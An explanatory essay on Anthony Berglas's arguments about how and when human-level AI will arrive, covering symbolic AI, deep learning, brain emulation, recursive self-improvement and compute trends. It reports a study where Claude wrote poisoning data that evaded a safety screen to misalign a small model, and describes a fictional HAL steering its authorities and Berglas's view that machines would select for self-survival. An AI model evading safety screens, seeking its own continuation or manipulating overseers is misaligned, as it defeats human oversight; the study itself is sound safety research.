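# Anthony Berglas on how and when human-level AI will arrive

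## Who Anthony Berglas is and what Berglas means by a computer that thinks

Anthony Berglas is a software writer who has argued since 2008 that computers will eventually think. Berglas makes the case in an essay, a forum post and a self-published 2015 book, covering both how such a machine might come about and why people should fear it. Writers on the subject now usually call such a machine artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning software that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) contrast AGI with "narrow" AI, which reaches human level in one domain, such as chess or arithmetic. They say an AGI would reach it in a wide variety of domains, including some new to it, and would understand ordinary language. They add that the term "AGI", unlike its near-synonym "human-level AI", does not presume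 a human-like mind. Berglas did not expect a human-like mind, because software can run on many computers at once, move between them and never grow old.

### The writings

Berglas had worked on at least one large government software project and had a low opinion of such projects. In the deadpan essay *Why it is Important that Software Projects Fail* (2008), Berglas argued that office automation only allows bureaucracies to become more complicated. The main example was the Australian Tax Office, which by Berglas's figures cost 1.33% of national output in 1955, before it had computers, and 1.23% in 2007. Another was a portal for government permits and fees that Berglas had helped to develop. It failed completely and cost taxpayers "a few tens of millions of dollars", but Berglas thought it was good that it failed.

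That scepticism carried over into the essay on AI from the same year, *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*. Berglas wrote that everyday computing had reached a plateau in the 1980s, when word processors, spreadsheets, databases and email took shape, and that faster hardware since then had mostly made room for slower software. AI was the exception, because a few laboratories were still making slow progress that almost nobody noticed. If AI ever produced a computer about as good at programming as people are, that computer could improve a copy of itself, and Berglas thought the result would probably destroy humanity. Berglas proposed a ban on making faster chips, but later gave up the idea as unworkable. Berglas kept revising the essay until a ninth draft in January 2012, then marked it as superseded by the book's website.

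Shortly before the book came out, Berglas posted *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The orthogonality thesis, put forward by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that a machine's goals are independent of its intelligence. Berglas called this "plain wrong" and attached long extracts from the book. Readers voted the post down, 19 to 6 by one commenter's count, but they also argued with it at length, and their objections are some of the best tests of Berglas's ideas.

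The e-book of *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* followed on 28 February 2015 and the 484-page paperback on 8 March. Berglas begins by asking whether computers could ever think and what it means to be intelligent. The second and largest part describes existing technologies: symbolic and logic-based methods, Bayesian expert systems, vision, speech, robotics and computational neuroscience. Berglas thought predictions should be based on real, practical technologies, and so covered these at length. The rest is about what thinking machines would want and do, and how partly intelligent software tools would affect society before such machines arrive.

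Symbolic AI means programs that reason by applying explicit, human-written rules to explicit statements. In an example from the 2012 draft, a logic program is given the statements that either the butler or the widow is the murderer, that nobody with an alibi is a murderer, and that the widow has an alibi. It can then deduce that the butler did it. A Bayesian expert system uses a model that human experts largely supply, and weighs evidence with probabilities instead of treating every statement as true or false.

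In machine learning, a program improves from data, so nobody has to write every rule. A neural network is one kind of learning program, made of many simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, and today's leading AI systems depend on it. Brain emulation is a different proposal, which would copy a particular brain's structure in enough detail for the copy to behave as the brain does.

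### Four marks of a thinking computer

In 2015, computers could already drive on suburban streets, control spacecraft and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Berglas took those feats as given in introducing *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity*, and asked whether a computer could ever be self-aware, create original ideas, develop its own goals, and write complex computer programs. This list describes what computers seemed to lack, but it hardly defines thought. The four abilities also differ a good deal in how anyone could check for them.

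Programming ability is easy to test, because an examiner can set a specification, run what the machine produces and count the failures. Original ideas are harder to test. Specialists can establish that a proof is correct and that nobody had published it before, but they cannot settle the objection that the program merely recombined what it had absorbed, because nobody has a measure of how much recombination human originality involves. Berglas saw this difficulty and discusses the limits of the terms "creative" and "self aware" in the book.

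Self-awareness is the hardest term to define. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* attributes philosophical interest in thinking machines to the difficulty of treating thought scientifically and to the concept's great moral and legal importance. In many traditions, a being's moral standing depends on its inner states as well as its behaviour. A test of behaviour alone cannot satisfy someone asking about those states.

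However, Berglas often seems to have had a plainer sense of self-awareness in mind. According to one of the extracts on LessWrong, an AGI would presumably know its own mind, having helped to program it. An examiner could test for this by asking a program to find faults in its own code or predict its own behaviour. Passing would show that the program had an accurate model of itself, but not whether it felt anything.

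Berglas gives the fullest picture of a thinking computer in a piece of fiction. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, seemed to Berglas like a human being in a box, so the essay rewrites the film's television interview with a more plausible HAL. This HAL began its career by reviewing its own program and finding 10,345 errors. It recently redeveloped its "emotional state engine" to get rid of some uneasy feelings. It also decided for itself to launch the mission to Jupiter, then presented the analysis to the human authorities in a way that led them to agree. HAL shows all four marks, and its ability to program supports the other three, since it understands and revises its own motives by rewriting code. When the interviewer asks a crew member whether HAL has real emotions, the crew member answers that "he certainly appears to", but has begun to suspect that HAL's emotions and consciousness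 are unlike anything people can understand.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is hard to classify with any such list. Berglas wrote that it was "not in any sense conscious" but still played the best chess it could. By the four marks it was far from thinking. It wrote no programs and chose no goals, and any originality in its moves came from a search procedure its makers had designed. Yet it played competently to win, even in positions that none of them had foreseen.

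Berglas argued that winning at chess served a deeper goal for Deep Blue, which was to go on existing. If it had played badly, its makers would have given up and turned it off, just as people throw away a toaster that does not toast. One reader objected that Deep Blue had no goal to exist in any ordinary sense of the word "goal", and that engineers could just as easily build an AGI to do one task and then shut down.

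The reader was right about the ordinary meaning of "goal". Deep Blue evaluated chess positions, and its own survival was not part of the calculation. Berglas was using the word as one might use it for an apple tree, whose genes persist because people look after trees that bear good fruit. Further down the thread, a commenter, apparently Berglas, grants that a rock has no goals because it is passive, but insists that a worm has the goal of existing even though it is not intelligent.

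If even a worm counts as having goals, then having goals doesn't require thought. The third mark must therefore require more, presumably goals that the machine has worked out for itself and could revise. The imaginary HAL, unlike Deep Blue, can decide that a good game matters more than winning. It finds beating people at chess trivial, so it studies its opponent's psychology and steers towards positions that the opponent will enjoy and has a real chance of winning.

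### Could a machine think at all?

Berglas's main argument that a machine could be intelligent starts from human intelligence, which, unless one believes in the supernatural, results from electrochemical processes in the brain. If engineers understood those processes and simulated them, they would have an intelligent machine. Berglas doubted that they would need to simulate the brain, because AI research suggested that there were many other ways to build such a machine. The argument assumes that nothing beyond physics is at work in the brain and that a good enough simulation of thinking would itself think. Berglas acknowledged that it does not show how hard building the machine would be.

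A second argument tries to supply that hint from genetics. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, little enough to fit on an audio compact disc of some 700 megabytes. About 1.5% of it encodes genes. Berglas supposed that perhaps a tenth of that has to do with intelligence, and took the difference between people and chimpanzees in the gene-encoding regions to be about 1%. Multiplying gives

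700 MB × 1.5% × 10% × 1% ≈ 0.01 MB,

or about ten kilobytes, the equivalent of a few typed pages. Human DNA has no room for some vast and arbitrary program, Berglas concluded, so a very few clever insights might be enough to solve the problem.

The figure of a tenth is a guess, and the calculation leaves out all the DNA that does not encode genes, where Berglas put the difference from chimpanzees at 5%. Counting every difference in both kinds of DNA, whether or not it bears on intelligence, raises the total to about 35 megabytes. That is over three thousand times larger but still small for software, so the claim that the recipe is compact still holds. The inference that a compact recipe is easy to find is much weaker, because a short program can be extremely hard to find and evolution had a very long time to produce this one. The genome also holds instructions for growing a brain that then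 needs years of experience, and Berglas conceded that babies do not start out intelligent. The calculation therefore limits at most the size of the learning procedure, not the amount of knowledge an adult mind acquires through it.

In the book's description, Berglas asked why 60 years of research had not produced a single intelligent robot. In the essay, Berglas answered that nobody yet knew how to write the software, but that it would be "extremely reckless" to conclude from this that nobody ever will. This argument shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle whether anyone will succeed. Berglas also accepted that the problem might be too hard for people to solve.

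Another objection, which Berglas took seriously, is that computers shuffle symbols without understanding them. A program that stores the facts that sparrows are birds and that birds have feathers can deduce that sparrows have feathers, but it doesn't know what a feather is, and it would work just as well if the word were replaced with "S-123". Adding facts (feathers are long, flat and light, with a hollow tube) only adds more symbols. Berglas held that understanding a feather requires being able to see and touch it. The reply is that computers can have cameras and other sensors. When the essay was written, a computer could already learn from a real feather to recognise others, in limited contexts. The objection therefore applies to programs that deal only in symbols, but it doesn't settle what a machine with senses might come to understand.

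Some philosophers accept that a machine might behave intelligently but ask whether its intelligence would be real or only simulated. Berglas dismissed this as "a non-question" because those who ask it cannot name any measurable property that real intelligence has and simulated intelligence lacks. This is a convincing reply about danger, because a machine that took over the world would do the same damage either way. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether switching the machine off would wrong it. It also conflicts with the first of the four marks if self-awareness means inner experience, since that is the kind of unmeasurable property Berglas rejects here. The two are consistent only if "self-aware" means that a program has information about its own workings.

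One mathematical objection to the idea that a computer could think rests on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements that it cannot prove. Berglas took this to mean that a computer could never be omniscient, and answered that people are not omniscient either. That answers a loose version of the objection, but the physicist Roger Penrose, whose *The Emperor's New Mind* Berglas lists in his bibliography with a rude remark, made a tighter one. Penrose argued that people can see that the unprovable statement is true, so the human mind must be doing something no formal system does. The usual reply is that people can see this only if they already know the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a human mind.

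Penrose also looked to quantum physics to explain what he thought the brain could do and a computer could not. Berglas thought it "most unlikely" that brains work at the quantum level, but he gave no evidence. Even if brains did use quantum effects, an engineer copying one might need a quantum computer, which is still a machine, and the other routes to intelligence would be unaffected. Penrose made the stronger claim that the brain relies on physics no computer could ever calculate, but this would block those routes only if intelligence itself required such physics.

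### Why the date mattered

Berglas also held that natural selection would shape the goals of thinking machines, whatever their makers intended. He thought the machines best at surviving would outlast the others and would have little reason to keep people around. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to a later argument of this kind, objects that people decide which systems survive and can select docile ones, though it accepts that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

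Berglas believed that asking when computers would think meant asking how long people had left. Berglas also considered the view that machines replacing people would be one more step in evolution, and something to celebrate, and responded by mentioning two little daughters: "AI means their death, so it matters to me."

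## The routes to general intelligence as they looked in 2015, and what became of them

When Berglas's book came out in 2015, AI had produced self-driving cars and won at *Jeopardy!*, but it had still not produced an intelligent robot. Berglas described the field's strong start in the 2012 draft of the essay. By the early 1970s, programs could prove substantial theorems in logic, beat most people at chess and solve differential equations better than most mathematics undergraduates. One highlight was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversing about a pile of toy blocks. A user could tell SHRDLU that a "steeple" was a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and it would add the word to its vocabulary. The program ran on a computer far weaker than a basic mobile phone.

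Progress then slowed. Berglas thought this was because researchers had done the easy things first, and because there was little demand for computers with common sense when people already had it. Berglas expected robots to increase that demand gradually, since machines that work in unfamiliar surroundings need some common sense. Early factory robots repeated fixed movements, but in 2005 driverless cars crossed rough desert tracks in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two years later, six vehicles got through simulated city streets among other traffic.

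Watson, the IBM program that won *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, went on to answer diagnostic medical questions. Shermer (2012) liked to ask people whether Watson knew that it had won. They always said no, but David Ferrucci, who had led the project at IBM, said yes. A program can store the statement that it won, but whether that amounts to knowing anything is an old problem for symbolic AI.

### Rules and probabilities

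A symbolic program reasons by chaining rules. Suppose it has two rules, that every penguin is a bird and that every bird can fly, and one fact, that Pip is a penguin. The program uses the first rule to conclude that Pip is a bird, then applies the second rule to that result and concludes that Pip can fly. Anyone can check that each step is valid, but the conclusion is false.

Berglas used penguins to show why strict logic copes badly with the everyday world. From the rules that all birds can fly and that penguins are birds, a program will deduce that penguins can fly. Adding the fact that penguins cannot fly produces a contradiction, because in traditional logic a new fact never cancels an old deduction. Weakening the rule to "some birds can fly" removes the contradiction, but then the program can no longer deduce that sparrows fly. Someone must also list what is false, since a program cannot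 conclude that a pig is not a bird just because nobody has entered a statement that pigs are birds. Logicians had found several ways round these problems, but Berglas thought these solutions generally traded usability against deductive power.

Another approach is to build uncertainty into the program's reasoning. Mycin, written at Stanford in the early 1970s, could analyse bacterial infections as competently as a person, according to Berglas, though Rheingold's *Tools for Thought* describes it as a strictly experimental assistant. Mycin attached a "certainty factor" to each rule, which handled uncertainty poorly. Bayesian networks, which use proper probabilities, later replaced this method.

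They rest on a rule for updating a probability when evidence comes in. Suppose 1% of patients have an infection, a test detects 90% of the cases, and it also gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy patients. For a patient who tests positive, the probability of infection is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9%.

Among 1,000 patients, 10 are infected and 9 of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy ones. A second positive result from an equally accurate test would raise the probability of infection to about 50%, provided the two tests' errors are independent. If whatever caused a false positive on the first test also causes one on the second, the second result adds very little.

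A Bayesian network is a diagram of which things depend directly on which others. A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no facts needs over a billion numbers (2³⁰ − 1), but a network needs at most 240 if each fact depends directly on no more than three others. Fast approximation methods from the late 1980s made calculation with large networks feasible. But people still had to draw the diagram and supply many of the numbers for an expert system of this kind.

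Hand-written knowledge was hard to scale because it took so much human labour. *Thinking Nets*, a 1994 book review, describes programmers extracting rules from experts in "tedious interrogations", and Cyc, a project to write down common sense in as many as 100 million rules. At one rule a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need more than 800 years to write them, not counting the time to find rules that clash, as the rules about penguins did. Experts also often cannot explain how they do their work. Most people can recognise a feather at a glance, but few could write instructions for recognising one that would work on a photograph.

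Neural networks did not require the interviews. According to the same review, networks trained on millions of past transactions detected credit card fraud better than expert systems built on experienced credit analysts' knowledge. The reviewer nevertheless rejected the conclusion that reasoning programs were a dead end, noting that they were still useful in robotics and commercial software.

The reviewer was right that symbolic methods would survive, though hardly anyone now expects to reach AGI by writing down common sense rule by rule. Symbolic methods are indispensable where a single mistake matters. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a small symbolic program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* lists compilers, operating systems and cryptographic libraries among the things engineers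 have verified with such tools. Even experts found the proofs slow to write and easy to get wrong. Galois was surprised that Claude, Anthropic's language model, could complete many of the steps, although it still needed a human project manager.

By August 2026 it needed much less help. A small team at Anthropic had a group of Claude agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The agents finished in eleven days. People occasionally commented on what to do first, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents worked in parallel on a tree of smaller statements, and checked one another's wording before trying to prove anything. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform the agents used, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million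 lines of code. Lean accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and Anthropic ran a separate comparison to check that the agents had proved the right theorem.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. That seems fair, since the agents closely followed the proof Andrew Wiles found in the 1990s. But the result is important for the old contest between rules and learning, because a neural network supplied the reasoning and a symbolic program threw out the steps that failed.

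Berglas had expected a mixture like this. He predicted that progress would "probably require a combination of techniques", perhaps logic, Bayesian networks, decision trees and "some predicates defined as neural nets". He compared the result to the *Eierlegende Wollmilchsau*, a German joke animal that provides eggs, wool, milk and pork. In his design, a neural network might decide whether an object was a feather and logic would handle the reasoning, whereas the Fermat project reversed these roles.

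The extracts in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* likewise describe an AGI as a collection of components, such as a theorem prover that the AGI discards when a better one comes along. This description fits how an agent uses Lean, but it fits the neural network itself poorly, because grammar, arithmetic and a knowledge of birds share the same connections there and nobody can simply remove one of them.

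### Learning from examples

An artificial neuron does very little. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one neuron has to score how likely an object is to be a feather, from its length (1.0 on some scale) and its flatness (0.5). With weights of 0.4 and 0.2, the score is

0.4 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The object is a feather, so the score should have been 1, and the error is 0.5. Training changes each weight by a small fraction of the error, say a tenth, multiplied by that weight's input. The first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.05 and the second by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. With the new weights, 0.45 and 0.225, the same object scores about 0.56, which is slightly closer to 1, without anyone having to write a definition of a feather.

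A deep network passes the outputs of one layer of neurons to the next, usually after a simple extra step such as replacing negative totals with zero. Without some such step, multiple layers could do no more than one. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the final error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Language models learn in much the same way, by predicting the next piece of a text and adjusting billions of weights when the prediction is off.

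Berglas gave neural networks one paragraph in the essay. He credited them with an "uncanny ability" to learn complex relationships from noisy data, and said they could solve harder problems if they had some memory. But they learned "unintelligible arrays of numbers", and he thought they would probably be of limited use for "higher level reasoning and introspection". Learning in a broader sense had a larger role. Once a computer could recognise real feathers, Berglas expected it to learn quite easily that most birds have them. The AGIs imagined on LessWrong would exchange improved "learning and planning components" and occasionally rerun a new learning algorithm on old data, which Berglas compared to raising a child.

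Even so, learning was only one component among several. The description of *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* lists logic, Bayesian expert systems, vision, speech, robotics and computational neuroscience, but not machine learning or neural networks. These are only examples, and by 2015 a good deal of the work on vision and speech used machine learning. But Berglas would probably have mentioned learning if he had expected it to take over the whole field.

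There was already evidence for deep learning by then. In the autumn of 2012, some months after Berglas finished the last draft of the essay, a deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2015 three leaders of the field, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published an article in *Nature* that called for operations on large vectors (long lists of numbers) to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols. Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, recalls the article as an attack on symbols from deep learning's "carefree, enthusiastic days", but the 2015 article was a much better guide to the next decade than Berglas's paragraph.

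Deep learning came to dominate image recognition, then speech recognition and translation. Researchers then used it to build language models that could converse, write software and use other tools. Engineers also use it to control robots, which Berglas had expected to create a demand for common sense.

The verdict on "higher level reasoning" has therefore turned out to be wrong, as the Fermat proof alone shows. The complaint about unintelligible numbers has held up better. Researchers can now trace some of what happens inside a network, but they cannot read its knowledge from its weights as they could read the rules in Mycin. For the same reason, it is hard to judge whether a network can introspect. A language model can explain how it reached an answer, but the explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

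Berglas also believed that the speed of computers rarely held AI back, and that the real obstacle was software. But for deep learning, at least, hardware had been a large part of the problem. Backpropagation had been well known since 1986, but networks with many layers became practical only when researchers had far more data and computing power to train them.

### Borrowing from the brain

People use the language of brains and neurons for three different kinds of work. Computational neuroscientists build mathematical models of real neurons and circuits, and test them against measurements from living brains. Engineers who build artificial neural networks borrowed only a loose idea from biology, and they care whether the network does its job. Berglas called the networks' relationship to real neurons "tenuous", which is still accurate. Brain emulation aims to make a working copy of one particular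 brain, and could succeed even if nobody understood why the copy worked.

In 2014, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of a book by Nick Bostrom, described two routes to machines far more intelligent than people. One was to develop intelligent algorithms by hand and the other was to replicate a human brain in great detail. Deep learning fits neither description very well, because people write a short training procedure by hand but don't write the skills it produces.

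Berglas wanted to know how powerful a computer would have to be to match a brain. By his figures, the brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with some 7,000 connections and firing up to about 200 times a second, which gives 1.4 × 10¹⁷ signals a second. But he thought brains and computers were too different to compare this way, so he used speech instead. An ordinary computer could understand speech almost as well as a person, and people use well over 0.01% of the brain to do it. He concluded that a machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop computer would probably be at least as powerful as a whole brain.

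A desktop computer performed a few billion operations a second, so the estimate comes to a few times 10¹³, thousands of times lower than the figure from counting signals. It is probably too low, because the speech software of 2012 mostly turned sounds into words, whereas the brain regions Berglas had in mind also deal with what the words mean.

Estimates for brain emulation are higher and vary enormously. *Slowing Moore's Law* gives a range from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ arithmetic operations per second, and predicts that supercomputers will reach the bottom of the range by 2019 and the top by 2111. The range is so wide because it is unclear how much detail an emulation needs. The low figure applies if modeling neurons as units that fire is enough, and the high figure applies if the simulation must follow individual molecules.

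A supercomputer passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022, only three years later than predicted, but nobody has since emulated a human brain. Emulation also requires scanning a brain at very fine resolution, then working out from the scan how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but found that the wiring diagram was not enough to predict what the worm would do.

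*Slowing Moore's Law* cites Berglas's old proposal to ban faster chips, and argues that slower hardware would make brain emulation less likely to arrive before an AGI that programmers had designed from scratch. If such an AGI needed only a few clever insights, as Berglas suspected, the ban would have mainly delayed brain emulation, which he considered unnecessary. But deep learning has needed so much computing power that a ban might have slowed it considerably.

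### Is deep learning enough?

Many specialists have doubted that present methods can produce general intelligence. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, and only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.40 and people in industry 2.29, while AI safety researchers averaged 3.57.

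Field had emailed 1,090 people, and about nine in ten did not respond. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme. It defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is a demanding standard. It also took place before the results of 2026, which might well have changed some minds.

Marcus has made the best-known case for doubting that deep learning is enough. In Nautilus he calls it a powerful tool but no panacea, and denies wanting to abandon it. His worry is that a network learns whatever patterns fit its examples, and those may fall short of the underlying rule. For example, the schoolbook method for multiplication works on numbers of any length because the same steps apply whatever the digits are, but a network trained on short numbers may do well on those and make mistakes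 on long ones. Marcus proposes combining networks with the symbol manipulation that LeCun and Hinton hoped to do without.

The usual reply is that networks can learn to handle symbols. For example, a general-purpose language model got 13 million lines accepted by Lean, a proof checker that rejects any proof with even one faulty step. It also seems to matter little if a network sometimes calls on a symbolic program, just as it matters little that accountants use spreadsheets. Marcus could fairly answer that a network with a proof checker is just the kind of hybrid he has been recommending. The two sides therefore disagree less on this point than they seem to, and a respondent to Field's survey might have counted such a system as either an existing paradigm or a new one.

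A more serious doubt is whether networks can learn tasks that are harder to check and practise than formal mathematics. There, a network can make as many attempts as it needs, because the Lean proof checker immediately identifies the failures. Most human work has no such check, and a robot learning to carry plates cannot drop ten thousand of them. Optimists expect simulation and skills learned from text and video to make up for the missing practice. If they are right, more training of the same kind should make robots better at coping with unfamiliar homes. Continued failure there, however much practice the robots get, would give sceptics a good case that the method is missing something.

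## How software could come to improve itself, and how soon

In the description of *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity*, Berglas predicts a succession of ever more intelligent software tools that people release and use in the real world. He did not expect a laboratory to produce a finished AGI all at once. According to the extracts in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, useful tools attract money and hardware, better components replace worse ones, and eventually a tool becomes able to program itself. Berglas also expected the tool to have more and more hardware to run on, because he saw no end to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The result is recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement a program makes to its own design helps it to make the next. Berglas thought AGIs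 would do this "over periods of hours rather than millennia".

The essay had described a more sudden process, in which a few clever insights might solve the problem and a small team anywhere in the world could complete the work. Events since then fit the later version better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each released a long series of language models, and the customers and investors that one model attracted helped pay for the next.

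### Useful tools and better parts

Berglas wrote that AI programs already "struggle to survive". They cost a lot to build, and there are always more possible programs than anyone can fund properly. A program that gets funding gains functional and political momentum, which helps it get more. Berglas, who had seen a costly government portal fail, added that usefulness is only one reason some programs do better than others.

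Competition for funds does not explain why the tools should become more general, since a chess program can keep its funding for years just by playing good chess. Sotala and Yampolskiy give an economic reason for generality. Adapting a narrow program to a new task often takes a major redesign, so a program that could learn many jobs without one would be a much cheaper substitute for workers. As narrow programs take over routine work, a larger share of the remaining work requires flexibility, which makes generality more valuable.

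Berglas's example of a better component is a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. An application for checking circuit designs might rely on a prover that solves 60 of 100 test problems in the time allowed. If someone publishes a new one that solves 80, the developers install it and never run the old one again, so in Berglas's terms the old prover dies. Later, the application might run the test and install the better prover by itself. Berglas thought this would make no difference, since the old prover dies either way.

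For the process to become recursive, the application would have to write a new prover itself, perhaps one that solves 85 problems, and that prover would have to make the application better at writing the next one. The new prover could do this by proving that a faster version of some code always gives the same results as the original. It matters a great deal who writes the new prover, because programmers might need a year to write one and can decide not to install it.

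Theorem provers are also an unusually favourable example, because anyone can count the problems a prover has solved and check its proofs. Learning and planning components, which Berglas also expected AGIs to develop, are harder to grade. A new planner may do better on the test and worse on everything the test leaves out. One commenter on the extracts pointed out that a program modifying itself has to predict the behaviour of a successor more complex than itself. The commenter worried that the successor might not keep the same goals, but a similar problem arises with abilities whenever the successor's work is hard to check.

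### Programs that write programs

Berglas argued briefly that computers would learn to program. Software already drew up timetables and allocated resources better than people could, and he thought that working out a series of steps was "essentially the same task as writing a computer program". This inference is too quick, because a program has to work for inputs its author has never seen, while a delivery schedule only has to work for one day's known deliveries. Programmers also often have to find out what the customer wants before they write anything. Scheduling software did well for decades without learning to program.

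Two years after the book came out, the roboticist Brooks (2017) wrote that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He thought that plentiful computing power did not mean anyone was close to a program that could do AI research and rewrite its own code. He considered AGI possible in principle, but much further away than many pundits believed, and perhaps too hard for people to build.

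Brooks was right about the programs of 2017, but his comparison is now badly out of date. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. Few students one month into a first programming class could write anything a maintainer would accept.

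To improve itself, however, a program must get many changes right in a row. If it got each change right half the time and made five changes, each building on the last, the chance of getting all five right would be about 3% (0.5⁵), assuming the failures are independent. Real systems can do better, because tests catch many faults and the program can try again. But a fault that the tests miss may make the program worse at finding the next one.

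AI already does a good deal of AI research. It writes most of the leading laboratories' code and can take on parts of an experiment that used to need a researcher. In one study, an AI also worked out how to change another AI through its training. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude practised against the screen and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly by writing fiction and role-play.

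But Claude was helping researchers, who set up the work and decided what to do with the results. An AI that improved itself unaided would have to keep getting better without any further work from people.

If AI does half the work of a research project almost instantly, while people still need their usual time for the other half, the project finishes twice as fast. If only a tenth of the work needs people, it finishes up to ten times as fast, and at a hundredth, up to a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, when the last few human tasks disappear. Slow, steady automation could therefore produce the sudden takeoff that Berglas expected.

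### Hours or millennia?

Berglas chose "hours" to contrast with biological evolution, in which genes recombine more or less at random over very long periods. An AGI would choose its new components deliberately. This would plausibly be faster than evolution, but it could still take anywhere from hours to millennia.

In the essay, Berglas compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. The machine would make only small improvements at first, then become "better and better at becoming smarter". But a chain reaction grows only if each atom that splits causes, on average, more than one other atom to split; otherwise it dies out. Similarly, a program might make itself 10% better, then a further 5%, then 2.5%, with the gain halving each time. It would improve for ever but never become more than about 21% better than when it started. For an explosion, each improvement must lead to another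 of at least similar size, and the improvements must not take longer and longer to find.

Berglas's own HAL at first follows the pattern in which self-improvement dies out. It found thousands of errors in its first review, 234 more in its second and none after that. Debugging ends because a program has only so many bugs. But HAL adds that "improvements are ongoing", so it must have found something else to improve.

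Some writers expect all such improvement to stop eventually. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Drew McDermott, who pointed out that there are no good examples of algorithms that anyone could improve indefinitely. For example, even the best possible method of sorting eight items by comparing two at a time needs at least 16 comparisons in the worst case, because the items can start in 40,320 different orders and 15 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 32,768. David Deutsch argued that human minds are already universal reasoners, so computers could at best speed up the experimental work of testing and refining theories.

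Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that a machine could outperform people without being qualitatively smarter. If it thought twice as fast as people, it could beat them at any intellectual task with a time limit, other things being equal, and it could also copy itself. This seems right, and it weakens McDermott's objection, since self-improvement that eventually stops could still take a machine far beyond human ability.

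Nobody knows how far software could improve itself. Berglas thought the limit was probably high, because a small genetic change seemed to account for the huge difference in intelligence between apes and people. He concluded that going beyond human intelligence might not be much harder than matching it. However, people ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today but could not write, so a good part of the gap between people and apes must come from knowledge built up over many generations.

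"Hours" also seems too short given present methods. An agent can install a better tool, or rewrite the software around a language model, in an afternoon. But improving the model itself usually requires more training, and a large training run takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. An AI that designed its successor overnight would still have to wait for it to be trained, unless it also found a much quicker way to train.

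### Faster chips and better algorithms

Berglas saw "no reason to suggest that Moore's law will come to an end", and asked readers to imagine doubling their ability to think every two years or so. This is slightly at odds with his view in the essay that software, and rarely hardware, held AI back. The two claims are compatible if hardware matters most once an AGI exists and can use every new chip.

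Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had given hardware a larger role. In 1997 he argued that AI tended to improve at the same pace as the machines available to researchers, and he predicted that cheap machines would have the power to match a human brain in the 2020s. Berglas's estimate that one brain equals ten thousand desktop computers implies a later date. Ten thousand is about 13.3 doublings, so if each takes two years, an ordinary desktop would match a brain's power about 27 years after the 2012 draft, in around 2039. Berglas did not make this calculation, and he thought that specialised machines could reach the same power very soon.

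The supply of computing power for AI has grown faster than Moore's law alone would suggest. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would give only about 1.4-fold a year. Much of the difference comes from companies buying more chips, which depends on how much they are willing to spend. Growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023.

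Even so, better algorithms have contributed more than extra chips to the recent growth in model capabilities, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 600 chips one year takes about 100 the next.

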